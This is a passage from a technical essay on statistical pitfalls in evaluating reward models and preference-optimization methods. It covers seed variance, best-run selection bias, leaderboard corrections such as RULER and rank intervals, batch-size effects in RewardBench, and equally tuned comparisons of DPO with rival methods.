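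If σ is 1 point, a team needs about 16 runs of each method to detect a gain of 1 point, about 4 to detect a gain of 2 points, and about 63 to detect a gain of half a point. These figures assume that σ is known. A team that estimates σ from the same runs needs 17 runs of each method rather than 16 for a 1-point gain, and 6 rather than 4 for a 2-point gain.

The number of runs needed grows with the square of σ. Detecting a 1-point gain takes two runs per method if σ is 0.3 points, but 63 if it is 2 points. In the first case, even a single run is a tolerable guide. Only repeated training can show which case applies. In PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, two reward models with the same listed base model, data, learning rate and number of passes scored 72.9 and 71.9 on RewardBench 2. If only chance separates them, σ would be about 0.7 points, but two runs are too few for a reliable estimate,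 and Malik and colleagues don't say what differed between them.

Too few runs can also inflate published gains. Suppose the new method is truly 1 point better, σ is 1 point, and the team trains each method once. A lead is then significant only if it reaches 2.8 points, which happens about 11% of the time. So every lead that passes the test is at least 2.8 times the true gain. If only significant results are published, the published gains will be far too large, even though every team ran an honest test. This is one form of the winner's curse, the tendency of the best of several noisy results to overstate the quality of whatever produced it.

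### Choosing which run to report

The curse is easier to calculate when a team trains a method several times and reports the best run. Start with two runs whose scores follow a normal distribution with the same mean. The better score lies above the average of the two by half the distance between them. Two such scores are 1.13σ apart on average, so the better one exceeds the true mean by about 0.56σ. For k runs, the best score stays below a given level only if all k scores do. That has probability Φ(z)^k, where z is the level in standard deviations above the mean and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected excess is therefore:

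$$E_k\,\sigma = \sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz$$

Here φ is the normal density. The integral gives:

| Runs to choose from | Expected excess of the best run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |

When a team reports only its best run, going from one run to five raises the expected score more than going from ten to a hundred, so even a small search can inflate the result.

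A gain depends on both rows of the table, so the choice of baseline run matters too. Suppose the new method is exactly as good as the baseline and σ is 1 point for both. What the reader sees depends on which runs the team reports:

| New method | Baseline | Average apparent gain (points) | Chance that the new method leads | Chance of a lead of 2 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | One run | 0 | 50% | 8% |
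| Best of five | Best of three | 0.32 | 63% | 5% |
| Best of five | One run | 1.16 | 83% | 24% |
| Best of five | Worst of three | 2.01 | 98% | 49% |

In the last row, a worthless method appears to gain 2 points on average, almost exactly as in the invented table. Few teams would deliberately report their baseline's worst run, but a team may have three scores for the same baseline, one from its own run and two from older papers, and report the lowest. If those scores vary as much as training runs do, the effect is the same.

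The third row describes a more ordinary situation. A team runs its method five times over several weeks of development and runs the baseline once for comparison. This can happen without bad faith, and the paper may truthfully say that each number comes from a single run. In the invented table, a 2-point lead would then be fairly weak evidence, since a method with no advantage would produce a lead that large about a quarter of the time. If σ were only 0.3 points, the average inflation would be 0.35 points and most of the 2-point lead would remain.

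Choosing the best run of each method from equal numbers of runs removes the bias only if both methods vary equally. If the two methods have the same mean score, but the new method has a standard deviation of 2 points and the baseline has one of 1 point, choosing the best of five runs of each gives the new method a lead of 1.16 points on average.

Teams choose among settings more often than among seeds. Some settings are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose each setting gets one run, the true quality of the settings has a standard deviation of τ, and the noise between runs has a standard deviation of σ. On average, luck accounts for σ² ÷ (σ² + τ²) of the winner's lead over the mean. With five settings and both standard deviations at 1 point, the winner scores on average about 1.64 points above the mean, and half of that lead would disappear in a new run. The 72.8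 on RewardBench 2 was also the best of several runs, so it may be inflated in the same way.

A team can also choose which result to feature. If it tests a worthless method on ten unrelated benchmarks, there is a 22% chance that at least one shows the method significantly ahead. Holm's procedure corrects for this using p-values. A p-value is the chance of a lead at least as large as the one observed if there were no true difference. The procedure compares the smallest of m p-values with 5% ÷ m, the next smallest with 5% ÷ (m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. *evalci* applies the correction to every pair of models it compares, so a user can't correct only for the comparisons that ended up in the paper.

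### The winner's curse on leaderboards

A leaderboard chooses among finished models instead of training runs, and the luck lies in the test items. The top entry is probably good, but it is also probably one that happened to suit this particular set of tasks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much this inflates the score in each place. They use the bootstrap, a method that imitates drawing a new benchmark by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. Their version has five steps:

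1. From a benchmark of N tasks, draw m tasks at random, allowing repeats. The default m is N to the power 0.9, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500. Keep all models' results on each drawn task together.
2. Score and rank all the models on the drawn tasks.
3. For each place, take the model that landed there and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences for each place.
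5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because a smaller sample has more noise than the full benchmark, and subtract the result from the published score in that place.

The usual bootstrap draws as many tasks as the benchmark has. It works poorly for rankings because it treats small gaps between nearly equal models as real, even if chance created them. Drawing fewer tasks adds noise, which makes these gaps matter less. In a simulation where Xu and colleagues knew each model's true score, the usual bootstrap removed about 68% of the inflation in the winner's score, and their version, which draws fewer tasks, removed about 85%.

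The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population, that each task's score lies between 0 and 1, and that the set of models is fixed. It allows any amount of overlap between the tasks on which different models succeed or fail. The proof that the correction works also assumes that the models fall into groups, with exactly equal true scores within each group and clear gaps between groups. The paper calls this an idealization.

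Under these assumptions, the inflation follows the best-of-k calculation, with sampling error in place of σ. In one of the paper's examples, two models have true accuracies of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about 2.24 points. The best-of-two rule predicts that the winning score will be 0.56 standard errors, or 1.26 points, too high. The exact figure in the paper is 1.25 points, and the worse model wins 43% of the time.

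Xu and colleagues applied the correction to 14 benchmarks. The top score fell by between 0.09 and 3.86 points, and by more than 1 point on seven of the benchmarks. The two largest drops were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks each. The top score fell by 3.86 points on the instruction-following part of LiveBench and by 3.07 on a test of airline customer service. On AlpacaEval 2, which is much larger, the top raw win rate fell by about 0.5 points.

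On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first with 79.2%. Their corrected score is 78.3%, which is 0.9 points lower. Because they are tied, this correction is the average of those for first place (1.12 points) and second place. If the 13 entries in the leading group were equally good and their results unrelated, the best-of-k rule would give an inflation of about 3 points. The estimated inflation is much smaller, probably because the entries tend to solve the same tasks and are not all equally good.

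The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025. The median rise was 0.8 points, and seven of the 13 were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9. This is a good reason to be suspicious of small records, but those seven gains may still be real. The previous record holder had also come first on the same tasks, so its score was inflated too, and some of the inflation cancels in the difference between the two scores. For example, the paper's corrections reduce the gap between first and fifth place from 2.40 points to 2.13, a much smaller reduction than they make to the leaders' scores. A paired comparison with the previous record holder is a more direct test of whether a new record is real.

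The correction also depends on the sample size, m. Smaller samples raise the correction for first place on SWE-bench Verified from 1.1 points to as much as 1.9. Over the range the paper tested, the default m gave the smallest correction on every benchmark, so the published corrections are cautious.

To test the method on real data, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark at random into two halves. They ranked the models on one half, then scored the winner on the other, where selection had not inflated its score. Across the 14 benchmarks, with 200 splits each, the winner's score on the first half was too high by 2.38 points on average. After the correction, the average error was 0.73 points. Both figures would be smaller on the full benchmarks, because halving the number of tasks makes the inflation about 1.4 times as large.

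The correction works less well on some benchmarks than the average suggests. It cut the error from 1.96 points to 0.18 on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 7.83 to 3.22 on LiveBench's instruction-following tasks. On the airline tasks, it left the winner's score 1.59 points too low. It can also subtract too much when one model is clearly ahead. In a simulation with a 10-point gap, the winner's true inflation was under 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18.

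A well-corrected score is still imprecise. In the simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, the correction cut the winner's average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical size of the error in any one winner's score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because removing a bias doesn't remove the sampling error.

### How certain a rank is

In many papers, coming first matters more than the score. Xu and colleagues therefore use the same random draws to count how often each model lands in each place. They combine these counts with the score corrections in a Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report, or RULER. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed model in 26.4%. The central 80% of each leader's ranks ran from first to sixth.

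RULER then groups models into tiers, adding a model to a tier as long as all the rank intervals in it share at least one place. Thirteen models share the top tier on SWE-bench Verified, and 12 of the 14 benchmarks have more than one model at the top. The size of a tier depends on how wide the intervals are and on whether tasks from the same source resemble one another. Using 99% intervals instead of 80% expands the top tier on SWE-bench Verified from 13 models to 29. The benchmark's 500 tasks come from only 12 software projects, and letting all the tasks from a project vary together shrank the top tier to four models but hardly changed the correction for first place.

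Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build rank intervals from paired tests that compare each model with every other model on the same items, using Holm's procedure to correct for the number of tests. A model's best possible place is one plus the number of models that are significantly better. Its worst possible place is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. This also works for the small tables in method papers. If a new method tops a table of five but is significantly better than only two of its four rivals, its interval runs from first to third place.

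In simulations, these intervals contained the true rank about 98% of the time when some models were equally good, and 99.9% of the time when none were. Intervals from the usual bootstrap contained it only 66% of the time with ties, and about 98% without them. The bootstrap's failure with ties is a serious weakness because near-ties are common at the top of a leaderboard. RULER draws fewer tasks than the usual bootstrap, so this result doesn't apply to it directly, but its intervals have no comparable guarantee for a benchmark of a given size. The guarantee from paired tests holds for a model that the reader picks in advance, but not necessarily for whichever model came first.

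Neuhof and Benjamini also predict a model's rank on a new kind of task from the range of its ranks on the tasks already in the benchmark. The method needs more tasks than most reward-model benchmarks have. If the six domains of RewardBench 2 counted as tasks, it could not guarantee even 71% coverage unless its prediction intervals stretched to the ends of the ranking.

All of these methods treat the models as fixed. RULER corrects for the choice of test items but not for the training seed, because it contains only one finished model for each entry. If a lucky seed produced an unusually good model, that model deserves its high rank and its users benefit, but it would be wrong to credit the paper's method, since the next run would probably score lower. For the same reason, these methods can't correct for weak baselines. If a baseline scores 90 because it was trained with a poor learning rate,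 it will score about 90 on any similar set of test items, so a larger benchmark would only make the 2-point gain look more certain.

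## How far identical training runs differ

A lucky training run could plausibly explain a 2-point gain only if runs that differ only in their seed commonly score a point or more apart. Few teams have trained a reward model repeatedly, which is necessary to measure σ, the standard deviation of scores across such runs.

### The same recipe, 25 times

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, repeated both the pretraining of the base model and the reward-model training. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then turned each base model into a reward model five times for each of three tasks, again with different seeds. That gave 25 reward models per size and task, or 225 in all.

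The reward models judged summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), replies from a chat assistant (Helpfulness), and whether a summary agrees with its source (XSum/NLI). The table gives the mean accuracy of each set of 25 on data resembling their training data, with the standard deviation between models:

| Base model size | TL;DR | Helpfulness | XSum/NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
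| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

The nine standard deviations range from 0.3 to 1.2 points, with a median of 0.7. They show no clear trend with model size, so these results give little reason to expect larger models to vary less between runs.

A spread of this size matters more when the gain is small. On TL;DR, going from the smallest model to the middle one adds 3.5 points, and a single run of each would almost always show the improvement. On Helpfulness, going from the middle model to the largest adds only 0.7 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the middle model would score higher in about one in six comparisons of single runs, even though the largest has four times as many parameters.

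These figures probably overstate σ for a typical reward-model paper, because they combine the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. Most teams download one base model and build every reward model on it, so only the fine-tuning seed varies. On the other hand, the test data resembled the training data, which makes it easier for the models to agree.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

The 25 models looked much less alike when Eisenstein and colleagues used them for best-of-N sampling. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time, for both TL;DR and Helpfulness and at all three sizes. Changing the seed would therefore usually have changed the response a user received. Two models choosing at random would differ 94% of the time, so the reward models did agree considerably more often than chance.

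Accuracy can hide differences between runs because it depends only on how many pairs a model gets wrong, not on which ones. Suppose two reward models are each right on 70% of pairs. They never disagree if they fail on the same pairs, disagree on 42% of pairs if their errors are independent, and disagree on 60% if they never fail on the same pair.

Best-of-16 is also a harder test of agreement than a single pair, because two models pick the same response only if both prefer it to all 15 others. Some of the disagreement is harmless, since several of the 16 summaries may be almost equally good and it hardly matters which of those a user gets.

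But Eisenstein and colleagues also found evidence of real errors. They took the response that one reward model had ranked first and scored it with the other reward models, which gave it a lower score on average. This is the winner's curse again, since a response often comes first partly because the model overrates it. Reward models that shared the first model's pretraining seed scored the response higher than those that didn't, because they had inherited some of the same errors. This gap did not disappear in the larger models. A team that repeats only the fine-tuning will therefore underestimate how much its reward model's choices depend on chance.

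Training a policy increases the disagreement between reward models. The researchers trained TL;DR policies with PPO, sampled five responses per prompt at regular intervals, and compared how different reward models ranked them. The rankings diverged as training went on, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak. The policy learns to produce responses that its own reward model scores highly, including some that other reward models, equally accurate on data similar to their training data, would score low.

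If a team trains one reward model and then repeats PPO with three seeds, the spread in the policy results reflects variation between PPO runs but not between reward-model runs. The image-editing experiments in *Joint Reward Modeling* had this limitation. A different reward-model seed might have shifted all three results in the same direction.

### Raw scores exaggerate the disagreement

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan report much larger variation in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*. They ran ten reward models, trained on the same data with the same settings, on the original RewardBench. The ten scores for the same response, on a scale of 1 to 20, typically had a standard deviation of about 2.

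Much of this comes from constant offsets between the models, which don't affect their preferences. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also measured the variation in the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores, where such an offset cancels. Their median variances correspond to these standard deviations:

| RewardBench section | Chosen response's score | Chosen score minus rejected score |
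|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Chat Hard | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Safety | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Reasoning | 2.1 | 0.1 |

Almost all of the variation disappears in Reasoning, and about three quarters of it disappears in Chat Hard. But the mean variance in Chat Hard is more than three times the median, so the models disagreed strongly on a minority of pairs.

Even the right-hand column doesn't show how often the models preferred different responses. One model may score the chosen response 2 higher than the rejected one and another may score it 5 higher, and both are correct. A model whose scores are more spread out than the others' would add to this variance without changing any preferences. That may be why Chat has the largest figure. Its pairs are relatively easy, so the score gaps are probably large, and a difference in scale changes a large gap more than a small one. Measuring how much the preferences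 vary would require the ten accuracies or a count of the pairs on which the models disagree, and the paper reports neither for these models.

The models are also less independent than the description "independently trained" suggests, because they differ only in the output layer, the last step of the calculation. According to an appendix, the team first trained one complete reward model, built on Google's Gemma 2B. They then attached nine more output layers, froze everything else, and trained the ten output layers for half a pass over the data. Each output layer has only 2,048 of the model's billions of weights. This approach cut the training time from 51 hours to 7.

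The experiment could understate the true variation, because ten full training runs would have given the models more ways to differ. It could also overstate it, because some of the spread may be left over from initial weights that a longer run would have corrected. At the learning rate used, a weight could move by only about 0.02 in total, which is about the size of the random values such layers usually start with. The results show that reward scores can vary with the seed, but they don't provide an estimate of σ that a reader could apply to a leaderboard.

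### Eighty policies per method

A related paper by the same team, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, uses the same ten output layers but contains a more useful experiment. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 80 times with ordinary PPO and 80 times with a cautious version that holds the policy closer to its starting point where the ten scores disagree. A larger reward model then judged the results:

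| Method | Mean reward | Standard deviation between policies | Policies no better than the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.31 | 0.28 | 29% |
| Cautious PPO | 0.34 | 0.11 | 5% |

The two means are statistically indistinguishable, even with 80 runs each. A paper with one run per method would still have shown one method ahead. Given these figures, the cautious version would have come first about 54% of the time, and the size of the gap would have been mostly luck.

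A single run also could not have shown the real difference between the methods, which is that the cautious one is much more consistent. Nearly three in ten ordinary PPO runs ended no better than they began, so even the claim that PPO improved this model would have been unsafe after one run. If the scores are roughly normal, the last column implies that the starting model scored about 0.16 and that ordinary PPO gained 0.15 on average, about half its standard deviation between policies.

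Some of this spread is evaluation noise, because Banerjee and colleagues scored every policy on freshly generated responses. GPT-2 is also a poor stand-in for a modern assistant. The paper repeats the experiment with Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, but for those runs it prompted language models to give a range of rewards and drew each training reward at random from that range. This deliberately added noise, so those runs can't be used to measure how much ordinary PPO varies.

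### Two accidental repeats in RewardBench 2

The 120 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained for RewardBench 2 are closer to current practice than T5 or GPT-2. The team trained them to find good settings, not to measure σ, but they include the two pairs mentioned earlier with matching listed settings. One pair scored 60.0 and 59.1, and the other scored 72.9 and 71.9.

If the runs in each pair differed only in seed, the two gaps together would suggest a σ of about 0.7 points, the same as the median in the T5 experiment. But with only two pairs, a 95% confidence interval for σ would run from about 0.35 to 4.2 points, so the spread could be negligible or large enough to obscure most published gains.

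The seemingly identical runs may also have differed in more than the seed. An unlisted setting or the evaluation itself could have caused the gap of about one point, since results differ between the paper's tables by up to 0.6 points without explanation. The gap is therefore a good reason for caution about small differences, but it is not a clean measurement of seed variance.

That warning applies to some of the paper's own comparisons. The team built reward models on three successive stages of the Tulu 3 8B model: after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. With the combined preference data, the best scores were 68.2, 68.7 and 68.7. The half-point difference is smaller than either of the gaps above, so these results don't show that any stage is better than another. The best model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8, about four points higher. That gap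 would be difficult to attribute to the seed if σ is anywhere near 0.7.

If σ is 0.7 points, training also adds less uncertainty to a RewardBench 2 score than the choice of prompts, which has a standard error of about 1.2 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the fine-tuning study described earlier, the variance between training seeds was instead about twice the sampling variance. If the two variances add, a printed error bar of ±1 point should have been about ±1.7. A reader therefore can't assume that the same source of error is always larger, or that a value of σ for one kind of model applies to another.

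### One finished model, three scores

A reward model's score can change even without retraining. *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, an Interconnects newsletter post by the benchmark's maintainers, describes a problem that a user found in their software. The user tested one model, beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, on 985 pairs from the preference dataset UltraFeedback. Its accuracy was 42.9% at batch size 1, 47.6% at batch size 2 and 48.0% at batch size 3.

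Batch size is the number of texts that the computer processes at once. It should affect only the speed, yet here it changed the verdict on about 50 pairs. The maintainers found several faults that can make scores unstable:

- Computers round numbers during the calculation, and the rounding changes slightly with the batch. Higher numerical precision reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.
- The user had run the model without the chat template it expects, which marks where each speaker's turn begins.
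- The software cut long texts short. With at least one other model, this removed the end-of-text marker at which a reward model gives its score.
- Many published reward models have the wrong number of outputs, so it is unclear which number is the score.
- Models based on DeBERTa, an older architecture, did not handle batches properly. One of them received five identical copies of a text and gave them scores from −1.98 to −2.74.

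The maintainers stopped cutting texts short and moved the padding, which brings shorter texts up to the length of the longest in a batch, from the end to the beginning. They then ran several models again:

| Model | Batch sizes tried | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| beaver-7b, wrong template, before the fixes | 1, 5 | 43.1 | 47.7 |
| beaver-7b, wrong template, after the fixes | 1, 2, 3, 5, 20 | 46.5 | 47.9 |
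| beaver-7b, correct template, after the fixes | 1, 3, 5, 20 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| An older OpenAssistant model, after the fixes | 1, 5, 20 | 59.0 | 60.0 |
| A stronger model, after the fixes | 1, 5, 20 | 76.4 | 77.6 |

Rounding alone is unlikely to explain the first row. Small random errors would turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and most of the changes would cancel. But with the larger batch, the model gained a net 45 correct answers, while its mean scores moved by less than 0.001.

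Ties would explain this better. If a prompt fills the whole length limit, truncating the text removes both responses, and the model scores the same text twice. At batch size 1 the two scores are identical, so the pair counts as wrong if the software treats ties as failures. In a larger batch, rounding separates the scores at random, and about half of these pairs count as right. The post doesn't test this explanation, but it is consistent with most of the problem disappearing once the software stopped truncating texts.

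After the fixes, changing the batch size still moved each model's accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 points. Interconnects puts the unavoidable error at 1 to 3% on most results, and the reruns support the lower end of that range. The stronger model's average lead for the chosen response was three times the OpenAssistant model's, but its accuracy moved by about as much. The maintainers had expected better reward models to be less sensitive because they separate good and bad responses more widely.

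Accuracy rose with batch size for both of those models. A team that ran its own model at batch size 20 and copied a baseline measured at batch size 1 could therefore gain about a point from the difference in batch size alone. Scoring two training runs on different machines or at different batch sizes could also distort measurements of σ, because part of the gap between the runs would come from how they were scored.

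### When one run is enough

A team that trained each method once could argue that fine-tuning is stable enough to make repeats a waste of computing time. The argument has some support. The table shows how often a method with no advantage would appear to win by 1 or 2 points if each method has one run and both vary equally:

| Standard deviation between runs | Measured on | Lead of 1 point or more | Lead of 2 points or more |
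|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Eisenstein and colleagues' steadiest reward models | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | The median of their nine sets | 16% | 2% |
| 1.2 | Their least steady reward models | 28% | 12% |
| 1.4 | SimPO policies, from three seeds by Cho and colleagues | 30% | 15% |

When a reward model is tested on data like its training data, a 2-point lead from single runs is usually good evidence that the lead didn't come from a lucky seed, and a 4-point lead is good evidence in every row. The true risk that a seed produced the lead by luck may be lower, since the first three rows include variation from pretraining seeds and most papers hold the base model fixed. The percentages cover only random variation in training, so sampling error and any selection among runs add to the risk.

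The defence is much weaker for 1-point leads, which a method with no advantage would produce about one time in six at the median spread. It is also weaker for policies, because their training adds its own randomness to any quirks of the reward model, and in the GPT-2 experiment the spread was larger than the average gain. The defence also relies on measurements from familiar data, while benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 deliberately use unfamiliar prompts. Eisenstein and colleagues' models were nearly identical in accuracy, but their outputs began to differ on unfamiliar data.

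A single run also can't show which row of the table applies. A new method may vary more between runs than the baseline it replaces, as ordinary PPO varied more than the cautious version. An author who claims that one run is enough therefore needs a σ measured on a similar model, dataset and benchmark, and such measurements are currently rare.

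## What happens when preference-method baselines are tuned as hard as the new method

Repeating the training guards against a lucky seed, but it doesn't correct for a poorly tuned baseline. Training that baseline ten times only gives a more precise estimate of a poor score. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) say in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* that it is common to search for the new method's best settings and compare the result with a baseline at fixed default settings. They don't count how often this happens, but experiments that tune both methods show how much it can affect the results.

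Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these experiments for *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, using about 651 GPU-days to tune DPO and seven competing methods.

### Putting eight methods in the same setup

Like DPO, the seven alternatives train directly on preference pairs and calculate a response's score r from the probability the policy gives it. Most of them compare this probability with the starting model's, but SimPO doesn't. ORPO and ASFT use the odds, which are the probability of writing the response divided by the probability of not writing it.

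The methods also differ in what they do with the scores. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, so their loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise and have separate terms for the two responses. DPO and ASFT show the difference most clearly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

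$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\, r_{\text{chosen}}}\right) + \log\left(1 + e^{\beta\, r_{\text{rejected}}}\right)$$

Six of the methods need a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage, which trains the model to imitate example responses, before a preference training stage. ORPO and ASFT originally did both at once by adding the two losses together, and they had no β, which amounts to fixing it at 1. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave both methods a separate SFT stage, removed the SFT term from the loss and added an adjustable β. All eight methods then had the same stages and main settings.

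The separate SFT stage alone changed the ranking. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3.1 8B, before any tuning of the new β:

| Method | One stage, as first proposed | Separate SFT stage |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 14.8 | 24.1 |
| ASFT | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| DPO | (always two stages) | 23.4 |

A paper that compared DPO with the original ORPO would have reported DPO ahead by 8.6 points. With the separate stage, ORPO leads by 0.7 points on this measure, although DPO still leads by 2.2 points on both the raw win rate and Arena-Hard. Insufficient tuning of the one-stage versions can't explain the change, because their search was larger. It covered three learning rates, four weights for the preference loss, and one or two passes over the data, while the search for the two-stage versions covered three learning rates and one pass of preference training.

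Tuning β then added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT in the main Llama 8B experiment. On TL;DR summaries, it added 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. A team that left β at 1 for an ASFT baseline on TL;DR could have beaten that baseline by 40 points with almost any other method in the comparison.

The two-stage version is arguably no longer ORPO, since the method was meant to do everything in one stage. The experiment shows that ORPO's loss function can compete with DPO's, but not that the recipe in the ORPO paper can. For anyone planning to use that recipe, the relevant figure is 14.8.

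### How much of the advantage over DPO survives

For the main comparison, the researchers tried at least six values of β for each method, usually with four learning rates. They trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Mistral 7B on UltraChat, a set of example conversations, and then on preference pairs from UltraFeedback. For mathematics, where a program can check the answers instead of a language model judge, they used Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

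The table gives results for Llama 8B and mathematics scores, averaged over six tests, for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The number of settings is inferred from the search ranges listed for Llama 8B.

| Method | Type | Settings tried | AlpacaEval 2, best setting | AlpacaEval 2, mean of best three | Arena-Hard | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
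| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, every method performs about as well as DPO or worse. That summary is slightly generous to DPO, which has the lowest AlpacaEval score of the four pairwise methods and trails ORPO by 1.4 points. But a gap that size between single runs is weak evidence. If training runs vary as much as Cho and colleagues' SimPO runs did, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, a method with no advantage would lead by at least that much about one time in four, even before counting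 sampling error. In mathematics, DPO comes first at both model sizes, though only barely at 14 billion parameters.

In the scores that Gao and colleagues copied from the SimPO paper, SimPO beat DPO on Llama-3-8B by 3.8 points (22.0 against 18.2). In the tuned comparison, SimPO's lead is 0.8 points, and DPO scores well above SimPO's earlier 22.0. The tuned comparison used a later Llama model, so tuning may not account for the whole change.

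The mathematics experiment also tested AlphaPO, a newer method that adds a setting to change the shape of SimPO's score. On the smaller Qwen model, the team tried more than 70 combinations of AlphaPO's two main settings, but only one learning rate. AlphaPO scored 29.5, compared with 30.2 for DPO, for which the team tried 24 combinations.

Some differences remained. On Mistral 7B, IPO led SimPO by 1.5 points on AlpacaEval but trailed it by 6.4 on Arena-Hard (15.9 against 22.3), where the reported confidence intervals extend only about 2 points either way. SimPO had an additional search over its second setting on this model, but the best value was the one recommended in the SimPO paper. These results give some support to a claim that SimPO does better on Arena-Hard, but not to a claim that it is generally better than its pairwise rivals.

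The experiment also couldn't have reliably detected small advantages. The researchers trained each configuration once, and the uncertainties in their tables don't include variation between training seeds. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points, comparing one run per method has an 80% chance of detecting a true gain only if it is at least about 5.5 points. A rival could be 2 points better than DPO without the results showing a clear difference. Equal tuning has removed the evidence for several claimed advantages, but it hasn't shown that the methods are equally good.

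The tuning wasn't perfectly equal, as the third column shows. The team tried the fewest settings for SimPO because they used a single learning rate and the SimPO paper's recommended ratio between its two main hyperparameters, so SimPO benefited from tuning others had already done. The team also chose each method's best setting by its AlpacaEval score and reported the same score, which favours methods with more settings tried. This can't explain why the pointwise methods did worse, since they had the most. A bigger worry is that DPO and IPO did best at the highest learning rate tried and three of the pointwise methods at the lowest, so a better setting for those five methods may lie just outside the range.

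### What still matters after tuning

The gap between pairwise and pointwise methods remained after tuning. On AlpacaEval with Llama 8B, the four pairwise methods average 5.1 points more than the four pointwise ones. This is much stronger evidence than a lead for any single method, because averaging four runs on each side reduces the effect of random variation. If the standard deviation between training runs is again 1.4 points, that variation gives the difference between the two averages a standard error of about 1 point.

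Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the gap by comparing it with the gaps from all 70 ways of splitting the eight methods into two groups of four. For the 8B model, the actual split gave the largest difference on all four measures, so p = 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest value this test can produce. The four measures describe the same trained models, so they aren't four independent confirmations. Results for the 3B Llama model were mixed. The gap on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate was only 0.5 points, and on TL;DR seven of the eight methods scored between 90.2% and 92.6%, with a pointwise method scoring highest.

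Comparing methods that share the same score r is a cleaner test of pairing, because only the pairing differs. ORPO, which is pairwise, and ASFT, which is pointwise, both base r on the odds, and ORPO scores 7.4 points higher on Llama 8B. The researchers also built a pointwise version of AlphaPO. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the pairwise version scored 31.6 in mathematics and the pointwise version 29.2, but on the 7-billion-parameter model they were only 0.2 points apart.

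Their explanation follows from the two loss functions above. Suppose that, for some prompt, the chosen response has a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. Shifting both scores by the same amount leaves DPO's loss unchanged, since the gap is still 2. For a fixed gap, ASFT's loss is lowest when the two scores are equally far above and below zero, so here it falls as they move down together to 1 and −1. Part of a pointwise method's training therefore goes into shifting both scores together, which doesn't change their order. A model with little capacity to spare may then learn less about the difficult pairs.

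To test this, the researchers trained tiny networks on artificial data, repeating each configuration 1,000 times. When some prompts had higher scores for both responses, pairwise training gave better accuracy in networks of intermediate size. The difference disappeared in larger networks, and without the artificial bias there was no difference at any size. This shows that the mechanism can work, but it is less certain that it explains the language models' results. The paper has only a handful of real setups and no independent measure of which ones are "intermediate", so the same explanation could fit several other patterns of results.

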